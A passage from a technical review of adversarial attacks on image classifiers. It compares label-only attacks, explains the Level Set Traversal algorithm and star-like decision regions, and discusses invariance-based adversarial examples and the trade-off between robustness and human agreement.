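| 10 | 91.1% | 42.8% | 71.4% |
| 30 | not reported | not reported | 77.4% |

With 30 source images, GuidedRay succeeded in 36.2% of ImageNet trials after 500 queries, about as often as HopSkipJumpAttack did with one source image after 5,000 queries. But the other attacks were not run with 30 images. Reza and colleagues' test suggests that extra images would have helped them too, so the 77.4% is better evidence of the value of extra images than of GuidedRay's lead.

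Varying the patterns matters because failures tend to occur together. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues compared sets of patterns made by changing the source image slightly with sets made by changing it strongly. Individual patterns worked about equally often, 38% of the time with slight changes and 40% with strong ones. But 27% of the sets with slight changes contained no valid pattern, compared with 2% of the sets with strong changes. If each pattern had an independent 38% chance of working, even a set of 40 would almost never fail completely. So for some pairs, nearly every pattern close to the original one fails, and the attacker has to try something quite different.

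Yuan and colleagues report that the one-query test accepts 47.2% of the patterns from ImageNet source images. This is hard to reconcile with their other results, because when they tried 200 values of $r$ for each pattern, only about 10% of the patterns worked at any value. The 47.2% may be a share of just the patterns that work at some $r$, which would fit better.

### A different yardstick

GuidedRay's ImageNet results can't be compared with the success rates of QEBA or DBA-GP. A change of 0.2 in every value gives an MSE of 0.04 before clipping, well above even the loose budget of 0.01. Clipping lowers this to about 0.035 if the target image's values are spread evenly and the signs are random. The search stops as soon as it meets the 0.2 limit, so many successful images probably end up just below it. Without clipping, GuidedRay would have to reduce $r$ to 0.1 to meet an MSE budget of 0.01,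 and to about 0.03 to meet a budget of 0.001. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often it reaches these values.

Attacks that minimise the L2 distance can instead face a limit stricter than an MSE budget. The choice of limit affects HopSkipJumpAttack's reported success rate. After 5,000 queries on ImageNet, it succeeded on 76% of Li and colleagues' pairs at an MSE budget of 0.01, and in 35.5% of Yuan and colleagues' trials. The two studies used different networks and images, but they also defined success differently. Tangent is at a similar disadvantage because its geometry is meant to reduce the L2 distance.

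On CIFAR-10, every image within the limit of 0.03 also meets an MSE budget of 0.001, so GuidedRay would succeed at least 81.0% of the time under that budget. Its rivals would also do at least as well as they did under the 0.03 limit, and their rates could rise much further. Chen and colleagues' median MSE for HopSkipJumpAttack on CIFAR-10 was 0.000055 after the same number of queries, far below the budget.

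### Attacks on adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training lowers these success rates sharply. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, GuidedRay succeeded in 5.7% of trials after 5,000 queries, down from 81.0% without the defence. Tangent and Bounce succeeded in 1.3% of trials, and HopSkipJumpAttack in 1.2%. The results were almost the same for TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances robustness against accuracy on ordinary images.

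More queries hardly helped the older attacks. HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded in 0.9% of trials after 500 queries, and another 4,500 queries added only 0.3 points. GuidedRay's success rate rose from 1.9% to 5.7% over the same range.

The limit of 0.03 favours the defence, because developers usually train such CIFAR-10 networks to withstand changes of up to 8 grey levels per value, or 0.031. Larger changes are more likely to succeed. Vo and colleagues used RamBoAttack with 25,000 queries against another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. It succeeded about 10% of the time at an L2 distance of 0.3 (an MSE of 0.00003) and about 43% of the time at 1.0 (0.0003). They compared these rates with about 60% and 99% for an undefended network, but those two figures come from an untargeted test, so the defence's effect on targeted attacks is uncertain.

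The 43% is much higher than GuidedRay's 5.7%, even though an L2 distance of 1.0 is a smaller total change than GuidedRay's limit allows. Vo and colleagues used five times as many queries and a different network. Their attacker could also concentrate the change in a few places. A limit on each value prevents this, and a network trained against small changes everywhere may not withstand it.

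## How can an attacker with gradients keep the model confident along the whole path?

The label-only attacks mostly end beside the decision boundary, where "fish" scores barely higher than some other label. An attacker with gradient access can avoid this, because the gradient shows which changes will lower the classifier's confidence before the attacker makes them. Balasubramanian and colleagues use this in an algorithm called Level Set Traversal, designed for the stricter version of the problem, in which the classifier must stay highly confident in "fish" for every image on the way from the fish to the cat.

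### Following a contour line

A level set contains all the images with the same confidence in "fish". It is like a contour line on a map. A walker who follows the line stays at the same height, and the steepest way up is at right angles to it.

The same is true of images. Let $f(x)$ be the confidence in "fish", and suppose that a smooth path $\gamma(t)$ stays on the level set with confidence $p$. Then $f(\gamma(t))=p$ at every point of the path, so the derivative is zero:

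$$0=\frac{d}{dt}f(\gamma(t))=\nabla f(\gamma(t))\cdot\gamma'(t).$$

The direction of travel $\gamma'(t)$ is therefore at right angles to the gradient. For a short straight step $v$, the confidence changes by

$$f(x+v)-f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot v+\tfrac12\,v^{\top}Hv+\dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. If $v$ is at right angles to the gradient, the first term vanishes. What remains shrinks with the square of the step, so a step a tenth as long changes the confidence by about a hundredth as much.

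A walker on a contour can only go forwards or backwards, but an image of 150,528 values has 150,527 independent directions at right angles to the gradient. Level Set Traversal chooses the combination of these directions that leads most directly to the target image.

### The algorithm

The algorithm works with the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln f(x)$. The gradient of the loss, $g$, points the opposite way from the gradient of the confidence, so the directions at right angles are the same. Starting from the fish photograph with a correction $r$ of zero, the attacker repeats these steps up to 400 times:

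1. Take the difference between the target image and the current image, $\Delta=x_t-x$.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at $x$.
3. Remove the part of the difference that lies along the gradient:
$$\Delta_\perp=\Delta-\frac{g\cdot\Delta}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}\,g.$$
4. Subtract $0.002\,g$ from the correction $r$, then clip every value of $r$ to between $-0.002$ and $0.002$, about half a grey level either way.
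5. Form the new image $x'=x+0.01\,\Delta_\perp+r$.
6. Check the confidence. If it is more than 0.2 below the confidence for the fish photograph, stop and return $x$. Otherwise continue from $x'$.

Moving against $g$ raises the confidence, so the correction offsets the confidence lost in the sideways step. The correction is weak while the classifier is nearly certain, because the loss gradient is close to zero, and it strengthens as the confidence falls. Balasubramanian and colleagues also smooth the correction with a running average.

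A batch of 100 images took 102 seconds on one graphics card, or about a second per image. Each iteration took as long as one iteration of projected gradient descent, a standard attack. The algorithm needs informative gradients, so the attacker would have to approximate them for a network with random or non-differentiable parts.

### An example in two dimensions

Put the current image at $(0,0)$ and the target image at $(10,0)$, and let the loss gradient be $(3,4)$. The difference is $(10,0)$. Its dot product with the gradient is 30, and the squared length of the gradient is 25, so the attacker removes

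$$\tfrac{30}{25}\,(3,4)=(3.6,\,4.8)$$

and keeps $(6.4,-4.8)$. This is at right angles to the gradient, since $3\times6.4-4\times4.8=0$.

A full step would take the image to $(6.4,-4.8)$. The remaining difference would be $(3.6,4.8)$, the part the attacker removed, so the distance to the target image would fall from 10 to 6. If the contour is straight, no other point on it is closer to the target.

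The algorithm takes only 1% of the remaining step at a time, so its first move is $(0.064,-0.048)$. On a straight contour, 400 such moves cover 98% of the way to $(6.4,-4.8)$. To restore confidence, the correction would push in the direction $(-3,-4)$, which in this example moves the image slightly away from the target.

### Why so little distance remains in 150,528 dimensions

In a linear model, the score for "fish" is $w\cdot x$ plus a constant. The gradient of the score is $w$ everywhere and every contour is flat, as in the example. The closest image to the target that keeps the original score is at a distance of

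$$\frac{|w\cdot(x_t-x_s)|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}=|\cos\theta|\;\lVert x_t-x_s\rVert_2,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the difference between the two photographs. The MSE therefore falls to $\cos^2\theta$ times its starting value.

In the two-dimensional example, $\cos\theta$ was 0.6. If the difference is unrelated to $w$, the average of $\cos^2\theta$ in $m$ dimensions is $1/m$. Balasubramanian and colleagues' results for different numbers of steps imply that their ImageNet pairs started at an MSE of about 0.15. Dividing this by $m = 150{,}528$ leaves an MSE of about 0.000001, which corresponds to a typical error of a quarter of a grey level.

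A useful classifier distinguishes fish from cats, so the difference between the two photographs cannot be completely unrelated to $w$. The numerator in the formula is the gap between the photographs' scores, and the attack gets close to the target image when that gap is small compared with the length of the gradient. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives a similar condition for ordinary adversarial examples: a small disturbance can change a linear classifier's answer if $|w\cdot x|$ is much smaller than $\lVert w\rVert_2$. The attack can tolerate some alignment, because even if the cosine were ten times its typical value for unrelated directions, the MSE would end at about 0.0001, the strictest of the usual budgets.

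In two small CIFAR-10 networks, moving from one photograph toward another involved the networks' sensitive directions even less than adding random noise did. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, identified 200 directions in which the decision boundary curves most, and found that noise in those directions changed the label much more often than other noise did. The part of an adversarial disturbance that lay within these directions had 60% to 64% of its full length. The figure was 25% for random noise, as chance predicts, and only 9% or 10% for the difference between two random images.

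### How curvature gets in the way

In a real network the gradient changes from point to point, so a straight step at right angles to it leaves the contour. Suppose the contour is a circle with a radius of 100. One step of length 10 at right angles to the gradient ends 0.5 outside the circle. Ten steps of length 1, with the gradient recomputed before each, end only 0.05 outside, but they require ten gradients instead of one.

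Fawzi and colleagues measure this bending along a direction $v$ by the curvature

$$\kappa=\frac{v^{\top}H_Fv}{\lVert v\rVert_2^2\,\lVert\nabla F\rVert_2},$$

where $F$ is the gap between the scores of two classes and $H_F$ is its matrix of second derivatives. A sideways step changes $F$ by roughly $\tfrac12\kappa\lVert v\rVert_2^2\lVert\nabla F\rVert_2$. Near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found the boundary almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. This favours the attack, although Level Set Traversal spends most of its time far from both the boundary and any natural image, where they took no measurements.

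Many networks, including ResNet-50, use ReLU units, which make the raw score for each class piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece. Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that if a path crosses $n$ pieces in a space of $m$ dimensions (here 150,528), there are typically $m-n$ directions perpendicular to all $n$ gradients. If the gradients were perpendicular to each other and unrelated to the difference between the photographs, moving only in those directions would leave $n/m$ of the starting MSE. For 1,000 pieces that is 0.7%, or an MSE of about 0.001. Real gradients may be related to the difference, so this is a reason to expect the attack to work, not a proof.

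Correcting for the curvature reduced the error in tests on 500 ImageNet images against a normally trained ResNet-50. Without the correction, the RMSE to the target image averaged 0.093, with a standard deviation of 0.063, presumably because many runs lost too much confidence and stopped early. With a correction of at most 0.0002 per value, a twentieth of a grey level, the average was 0.007.

Longer steps also made the results less reliable. One hundred steps of 4% reached the same average RMSE as 400 steps of 1%, but the standard deviation rose from 0.001 to 0.012.

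### How close the attack came on ImageNet

For the main experiment, Balasubramanian and colleagues paired each of about 1,000 source images with five random target images from other classes. They attacked a normally trained and an adversarially trained version of both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The adversarial training had covered changes of up to 4 grey levels per value.

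They also report two measures meant to be closer to human perception. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares how a neural network responds to the two images and equals 0 for identical ones. The MSEs below combine each average RMSE with its standard deviation.

| Network | RMSE to target image | Approximate average MSE | RMSE in grey levels | SSIM | LPIPS |
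|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.008 | 0.00007 | 2.0 | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.0009 | 7.4 | 0.915 | 0.057 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.011 | 0.0001 | 2.8 | 0.973 | 0.024 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.002 | 11.7 | 0.898 | 0.219 |

With 400 gradients against the normal ResNet-50, Level Set Traversal reached an average MSE slightly below the median that the label-only attack CGBA-H reached in 20,000 queries. Its images were still well inside the region with the source label, so rounding them to whole grey levels is less likely to change the label than rounding the Boundary Attack's images, though Balasubramanian and colleagues don't report testing this.

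The 0.008 for the normal ResNet-50 depends mostly on when the run stopped. If each step removed exactly 1% of the remaining distance, an initial RMSE of 0.385 would fall to 0.141, 0.052, 0.019 and 0.007 after 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps. The measured averages were the same except for the last, which was 0.008, so the classifier's gradient hardly slowed the attack. With steps of 5%, the average RMSE fell to 0.004.

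The attack progressed more slowly against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, ending about four times as far from the target image after the same 400 steps. But Balasubramanian and colleagues note that such networks generally need more steps, so a longer run might also bring the error below 0.029.

Adversarial training also changed the kind of error that remained. The largest error in any single value averaged 0.046 (12 grey levels) for the normal ResNet-50 and 0.746 (190 grey levels) for the adversarially trained one. At an RMSE of 0.029, no more than about 230 of the 150,528 values can be that far off, so a few small spots must differ sharply from the target image. Balasubramanian and colleagues could sometimes see traces of the source image, such as parts of a terrier in a picture of a meerkat, and found them clearer with the adversarially trained DeiT-S. These are their own impressions,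 because they did not test the images on viewers.

The attack didn't get as close to the target image on CIFAR-10, where the adversarial training had covered changes twice as large. After 300 steps, the average RMSE was 0.020 for a normally trained network and between 0.109 and 0.127 for three adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks had average MSEs of 0.014 to 0.017, above even the loosest usual budget.

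### The straight line back to the source image

The algorithm keeps the confidence high along its own path, which can bend, but does not enforce this along the straight line between the source image and the finished image. Balasubramanian and colleagues then checked the confidence along that line. They also checked triangles with the source image at one corner and two finished images at the others. Each source image had five finished images, which gave ten triangles, and they tested 66 evenly spaced points in each triangle.

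| Network | Confidence for source image | Average along the straight lines | Average over the triangles | Share of triangle no more than 0.2 below the source's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 53% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 85% |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 71% |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 63% |

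The high average confidence along the lines is surprising because each line is almost the same as a plain blend of the two photographs, and the classifier must drop the source label somewhere along a plain blend. For the normal ResNet-50, an image on the line typically differs from the corresponding blend by one grey level halfway and by two at the end. These differences are enough to keep the average confidence at 0.96.

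On two of the networks, the average confidence along the line is higher than the confidence for the source image, probably because the corrections raise it. Confidence drops rapidly if the line continues even slightly beyond the finished image. This is expected because the target image is only a short distance away and the classifier gives it another label.

Balasubramanian and colleagues call this structure "star-like". A set is star-like if it has a centre from which the straight line to every other point in the set stays inside the set. Here the centre is the source image, say a goose, and the arms reach toward images of other classes, such as a terrier, a meerkat or a cleaver. They suggest there could be as many arms as images in all the other classes. They tested lines only to the images their algorithm produced, so their evidence shows that part of the high-confidence region is star-like,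 not that the whole region is. An average of 0.96 also allows for dips in confidence on some lines.

*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) made a similar claim earlier, describing a network's "ship" region as star-shaped because 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified ship images stayed inside it. That figure does not establish a star shape, which requires a single ship image whose lines to all the others stay inside the region. Those lines also connect two images of ships, whereas the path in Level Set Traversal ends at an image that looks like something else.

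The triangles show how much of the space between two arms belongs to the region. For the normal ResNet-50, an average of 51% of a triangle's points had confidence no more than 0.1 below the source image's. Relaxing the margin to 0.3 raised this only to 54%, so the classifier is either nearly certain of "goose" or much less confident, with little in between.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 stays confident over far more of the triangle than the normal one, which suggests that adversarial training made it less sensitive to large changes. A greater distance between its finished images and their targets, which would keep its triangles from reaching as far, is unlikely to explain the difference. When run for different numbers of steps, the normal network had an average confidence over the triangles of 0.70 at an RMSE of 0.052 and 0.61 at 0.019. At the adversarially trained network's RMSE of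 0.029, it should therefore average between 0.61 and 0.70, well below that network's 0.83. For DeiT-S, however, the adversarially trained version has the lower average confidence.

### The contrast with ordinary targeted attacks

An ordinary targeted attack can also make the classifier confidently label a photograph of a terrier "goose" by adding a small disturbance to it. The result may look just like the output of Level Set Traversal, but the classifier's confidence along the straight line from it to a photograph of a real goose is very different.

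Balasubramanian and colleagues measured confidence along the line between the two images for 1,000 pairs on a normal ResNet-50. With the ordinary attack, confidence in "goose" was high for the real goose and the altered terrier, but the median fell to nearly zero between them. With Level Set Traversal, the median stayed close to 1 along the whole line. The ordinary attack optimises only the altered terrier, not the images between it and the goose, whereas Level Set Traversal starts from the goose and keeps the label at each step.

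They describe the ordinary attacks as "disconnected", but a drop in confidence along the straight line does not prove that the two images lie in separate regions. A curved path might still join them. Fawzi and colleagues had already searched for such paths in CaffeNet, an older ImageNet network. They used 1,000 pairs of images, each made up of an ordinary photograph and an image from another class, altered so that the network gave it the photograph's label. For each pair, their method checks the label at the midpoint of the straight line. If the label is wrong, the method moves the midpoint to the nearest image it finds with the right one, then repeats the process on each half of the path.

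Fawzi and colleagues found a path for every pair of images. The paths were roughly straight, though a path can stay close to the straight line and still bend around the images that lose the label. The method required only that the classifier give the right label along the path. A repaired midpoint lies just inside the decision boundary, so the classifier's confidence there can be low. The paths show that the "goose" region connects the two images, but they don't show that a high-confidence path connects them.

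Later searches for paths between images with the same label had similar results. *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* (2023) reports that every pair had a path, though not always a straight one, in tests on a ResNet-50 with 25 pairs of points at a time. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, found that nearly straight paths usually connect images with similar predictions. They conjecture that this comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and happens even in untrained networks. If so, the existence of a path is weak evidence of what a network has learned, and the path's straightness and the classifier's confidence along it are more informative.

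### Related work from 2026

Level Set Traversal appears to have no direct replication from 2025 or 2026. Two papers from 2026 study the same kinds of region with other methods, and neither cites it.

A region can be connected and still have a hole, as a ring does. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes by joining four images with the same label into a loop and trying to stretch a surface across it. They split the surface into patches, checked the labels, divided the patches that failed and moved new corner points back into the region when necessary. This worked for all 6,000 loops they tried, 1,000 on each of six ImageNet classifiers.

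The method can miss small holes. In a test region with a known hole, it detected the hole when the radius was half a grey level or more, but missed it at a quarter of a grey level or less. The method also checked labels only at sampled points. Six of 8,450 extra samples from two of the surfaces had the wrong label.

These surfaces can bend, whereas the triangles in the Level Set Traversal experiment are flat, so every loop can be filled for a ResNet-50 even if its average confidence over the triangles is only 0.56. Only 16% of the ResNet-50 loops passed with the initial, undivided surface. The classifier already gave the four corner images the same label, and they were not near-copies of images from other classes, so the result does not show that the spaces between the arms of the star can be filled.

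Swaminathan and Akgün also compared trained CIFAR-100 networks with untrained ones, whose scores they adjusted to stop them from giving nearly every image the same label. They filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in the untrained ones. The other 643 attempts reached the limit on how finely the method could divide the surface, so it may still be possible to fill those loops. Training seems to make the surfaces easier to find, even if Vrabel and colleagues are right that untrained networks already have connecting paths.

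The other paper measures the size of the high-confidence region. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and followed the gradient until the classifier assigned the chosen class a confidence above a threshold, 0.8 on ImageNet. They repeated this many times and computed how widely the resulting images spread out. Their measure is the participation ratio,

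$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along the $j$th principal direction. It is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction, and equals the number of dimensions if the variation is the same in every direction. For a standard ResNet-50, it was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. For natural photographs of one class, it was about 20.

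The starting points probably account for much of the higher figure. Random noise varies equally in every direction, so if the gradient has to change it only slightly, the final images will also vary almost equally in every direction. A high participation ratio then means that almost any noise image is close to one the model confidently labels "goose". Level Set Traversal found something similar for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues also started from photographs and had to move slightly less far than when they started from noise.

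Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ones that better resisted ordinary attacks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 out of 3,072. The search also had to move further from the starting noise to reach these networks' high-confidence regions. Level Set Traversal ended further from the target image on every adversarially trained network than on its normally trained counterpart.

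## Is the classifier too sensitive or too insensitive?

Level Set Traversal can turn a photograph of a goose into a near-copy of a photograph of a terrier while a ResNet-50 still labels it "goose". The result typically differs from the terrier photograph by about 2 grey levels and from the goose photograph by about 98. The classifier looks too sensitive when the result is compared with the terrier, because a tiny change altered the label, but too insensitive when it is compared with the goose, because changing nearly the whole picture didn't change the label.

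Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, wrote both descriptions as conditions on the same image. Let $F(x)$ be the classifier's label for an image, as before, and let $o(x)$ be the label that people would give it, which they call the oracle. A morphed image $x^*$ satisfies

$$F(x^*)\neq F(x_t),\quad o(x^*)=o(x_t)\qquad\text{(too sensitive)},$$
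$$F(x^*)=F(x_s),\quad o(x^*)\neq o(x_s)\qquad\text{(too insensitive)}.$$

Only the reference image changes from one line to the other.

### The definitions

Under the 2018 definition, an image $x^*$ that an algorithm made from $x$ is a perturbation-based adversarial example of $x$ if $F(x^*)\neq F(x)$ and $F(x^*)\neq o(x^*)$. The change may alter what people see, so the definition includes a picture of a dog that an attacker turns into something people call a cat and the classifier calls a bus. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) excluded such cases by also requiring $o(x^*)=o(x)$.

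An invariance-based adversarial example of $x$ is a different image $x^*$ with

$$G(x^*)=G(x)\quad\text{and}\quad o(x^*)\neq o(x).$$

Here $G$ can be the classifier's label, its full list of raw scores or the output of one of its inner layers. Two images with the same output at an inner layer also have the same scores and label, but the reverse need not hold. The Boundary Attack guarantees only that the label stays the same. Level Set Traversal also keeps the confidence in the source label close to its starting value, although the scores of other classes can change. The 2019 paper also requires $x^*$ to be made by an algorithm, so an ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong does not count.

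These definitions put no limit on the distance between $x$ and $x^*$. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) add the limit $\lVert x^*-x\rVert\le r$ and require that people see a valid class in $x^*$. They point out that without the limit, a "trivial" attack exists. For a handwritten 8, the attacker can pick any image of a different digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8.

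### What the morphed image proves, and what the path adds

The same objection applies to the goose and the terrier. An attacker could run an ordinary targeted attack on the terrier photograph until the classifier labels it "goose", without using any goose photograph. The result would still meet the unbounded definition of an invariance-based example for every goose photograph that the classifier labels correctly. Its large distance from those photographs is not evidence about the classifier, because any picture that looks like this terrier is about as far from them.

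A low final MSE is therefore evidence that the classifier is sensitive around the target image. A classifier could agree with people everywhere except in a tiny region beside each terrier photograph, where it labels images "goose". On the way from the goose to the terrier, its label would change when people's labels do, and change back only in that region. This classifier does respond to the change of animal, yet an attacker who finds the region gets a very low MSE.

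A straight path of images, all confidently labelled "goose", rules out this explanation for the pair in question. Somewhere along the path people stop seeing a goose, but the classifier's confidence hardly changes. The classifier is therefore insensitive, but only in the directions the attacker chose. A plain blend of the two photographs loses the label, even though its midpoint differs from the high-confidence path by only about one grey level. So the normally trained ResNet-50 is too insensitive to large changes along the path and too sensitive to small changes away from it.

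The existence of a path is weak evidence by itself, since Fawzi and colleagues also found paths to ordinary adversarial examples. Those paths only had to keep the label, whereas Vrabel and colleagues looked for paths with low loss, and therefore high confidence. They altered a photograph of a revolver until the network GoogLeNet labelled it "golf ball", then corrected the straight line to it from an image of a real golf ball. One round of corrections left smaller barriers in the loss, and they report that further rounds remove them.

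The uncorrected straight line distinguishes natural from adversarial images better. In tests on 5,000 pairs of each kind, the median of the highest loss along the line was 1.79 between two natural photographs of the same class, equivalent to a confidence of 17%. The median rose to 5.99, or a confidence of about 0.25%, between a natural photograph and an adversarial example with the same label.

Some insensitivity is also unavoidable. Jacobsen and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that, for a linear classifier with scores $Ax$, the two faults depend on different properties of the matrix $A$. Sensitivity depends on its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Insensitivity depends largely on its null space, the set of input changes $v$ with $Av=0$. A matrix that turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 scores has a null space of at least 149,528 dimensions.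 Insensitivity to these changes is a fault only if they matter to people.

Their clearest example is a made-up task in 500 dimensions, where the classifier has to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. They gave the classifier a rule that measures a point's length but ignores ten of the coordinates. It is almost perfect on random test points. But an attacker can take any point on the inner sphere and increase the ten ignored coordinates until the point lies on the outer sphere, without changing the label. The attacker can also slide any point along the outer sphere, moving its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier labels it as inner. Both attacks end at a point on the outer sphere that is labeled as inner because too much of its length is in the ignored coordinates. The same error therefore looks like excess sensitivity if the attack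 started on the outer sphere and excess insensitivity if it started on the inner one.

### Different pictures with identical scores

In the 2018 study, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network to find out what real networks ignore. It turns an image of $m$ values into $m$ outputs without losing information, so running it backwards recovers the exact image. The classifier uses only the first outputs as class scores, 1,000 of them for ImageNet. The network $h$ maps an image $x$ to $h(x)=(z_s,z_n)$, where $z_s$ are the class scores and $z_n$ are the unused outputs.

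The attack takes one pass. The attacker computes the outputs for two photographs, combines the scores from one with the unused outputs from the other, and runs the network backwards:

$$x^*=h^{-1}\bigl(z_s^{\text{goose}},\,z_n^{\text{terrier}}\bigr).$$

The classifier gives this image exactly the same 1,000 scores as the goose. In the examples Jacobsen and colleagues show, such an image looks like the photograph that supplied the unused outputs, sometimes with coloured artefacts. They did not test the images on viewers. The network was a reasonable classifier for its time. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, between VGG-19's 28.7% and ResNet-18's 30.4%.

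They also attacked an ordinary ResNet, which cannot be run backwards, using 3,000 gradient steps to change one photograph until its scores matched those of another. They describe this as an adversarial attack on all the scores at once, so the same objection applies. The result may show only that the scores are very sensitive near the photograph being changed.

The test of the unused outputs avoids this problem. On MNIST, the normal classifier had an error rate of 0.39%, and a second classifier, trained only on the outputs that the first did not use, had one of 0.34%. The unused outputs therefore contained all the information needed to recognise the digit.

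In another experiment, each training digit had an added pixel whose position revealed the digit's class. A ResNet learned the training set perfectly, but its error rate was 73.8% on test digits without the pixel. When the background texture revealed the class in training but was random in the test, the error rate was 87.8%. No one optimised these test images against the network, so sensitivity to specially chosen changes cannot explain the failures. The networks had learned to rely on the pixel or the texture and made little use of the digit's shape.

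Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for getting the label right but not for using all the evidence for it. To fix this, they add a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the unused outputs, and train the main network to make that impossible. With this change, the invertible network's error rate fell from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test. On MNIST, the error rate of a classifier trained on the unused outputs rose to 27.7%. Guessing would give about 90%, so these outputs still held a lot of information about the digit.

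### Digits that change for people but not for the network

Tramèr and colleagues avoided the trivial attack in two ways. They limited the distance from the source image, and they made their images without consulting any classifier, so the search could not exploit a particular network's weak spots near the target. For a source image of an 8, for example, the procedure was:

1. Take all the training images of other digits and rotate, shift, stretch or slant them slightly, since such changes should not alter which digit people see.
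2. Choose the result that is closest to the source image, say an aligned 3.
3. To change as few pixels as possible, find the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
4. Paste different combinations of clusters into the 8, and use a generative network to judge which result looks most like a real digit of the new class.

On average, successful images of this kind differed from the source in about 26 of the 784 pixels. When the limit is on how much each pixel can change, the attacker instead blends the source image toward the aligned digit as far as the limit allows. Tramèr and colleagues used limits of 0.3 and 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

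Forty people each labelled 50 altered and 50 unaltered digits. They all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The table gives the share of altered images that people relabelled, then how often two networks agreed with them on those images.

| Change allowed | Relabelled by people | Agreement, undefended ResNet-18 | Agreement, network trained against changes of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% |
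| 0.3 in every pixel | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.4 in every pixel | 37% | 51% | 16% |

One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. At a limit of 0.4, people relabelled 88% of these.

The 55% is probably too high under the stated rule, which requires at least 70% of viewers to agree on the new label. The paper reports 55 such images, 34 that kept the old label and 18 without a consensus. These add up to 107, although there were only 100 images. The 2019 version gives 48, 34 and 18, which add up to 100. Its text also counts 14 relabelled images at a limit of 0.3, while its table gives 21%. The higher figures may include images for which the most common answer changed but fewer than 70% of viewers agreed on it.

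The 2020 paper's finding that every robust network does worse than an undefended one also depends partly on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 version, the undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the images with a few changed pixels, slightly less often than two of the robust networks, at 56% and 58%. The 2020 paper reports the same figures for those two but 80% for its undefended ResNet-18. At a limit of 0.3, the relabelled set has only 21 images, so 33% is seven images.

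### A correct proof about the wrong set of images

Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change within a given limit can alter the classifier's label. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a limit of 0.4. This means the network provably gives 87% of the test digits their correct original label, however an attacker changes the pixels within that limit.

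On all 100 automatically made images with changes of up to 0.4, the network kept the original label 96% of the time. Its agreement with people is 63% in the results section but 60% in the introduction. The 63% fits the other figures better, because people relabelled 37% of the images and a network that almost never changes its answer can agree with them on only about 63%. This agreement rate therefore depends mainly on how often the attack changed the label people gave. On the 50 digits altered by hand, agreement fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

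The proof is correct, but its limit is too large. A change of 0.4 can turn a black pixel fairly dark grey and a white one fairly light grey, which cuts the contrast between ink and background from 1 to 0.2. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the problem in the 2019 paper with a classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white. It withstands most changes smaller than 0.5 because the rounding removes them, but the rounding can also remove a visible grey stroke that turns a 1 into a 4.

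### The claimed trade-off

Developers who want a robust classifier usually require it to give the same label throughout the ball of images within some distance $r$ of a training image $x$. Let $r^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change to $x$ that makes people see a different class. If $r$ is larger than $r^*(x)$, the ball contains an image that people label differently from $x$. A classifier that gives the correct label for $x$ throughout the ball must get that image wrong.

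If $r$ is no larger than $r^*(x)$, the ball is safe but may be too small. Distances between pixel values do not match human judgment, so people may still give the original label to some images outside the ball. Training inside the ball does not prevent the classifier from mislabeling those images. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single radius protects against both kinds of error.

The half of the argument about oversized balls is stronger, because a classifier that is constant in such a ball must make errors, whereas a small ball only leaves them possible. A classifier that agreed with people everywhere would make neither kind of error, and it would not be constant in an oversized ball. The argument therefore applies to this way of training classifiers and does not show a limit on how good a classifier can be.

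Experiments by Tramèr and colleagues suggest a broader effect. When they trained networks against changes of up to 0.4, the networks agreed with people less often on the altered digits as the training limit rose. Even networks trained against changes smaller than 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended one, although changes that small are unlikely to turn one digit into another. The trained networks were also too insensitive to changes beyond their training limit, but mostly did not gain the intended robustness there.

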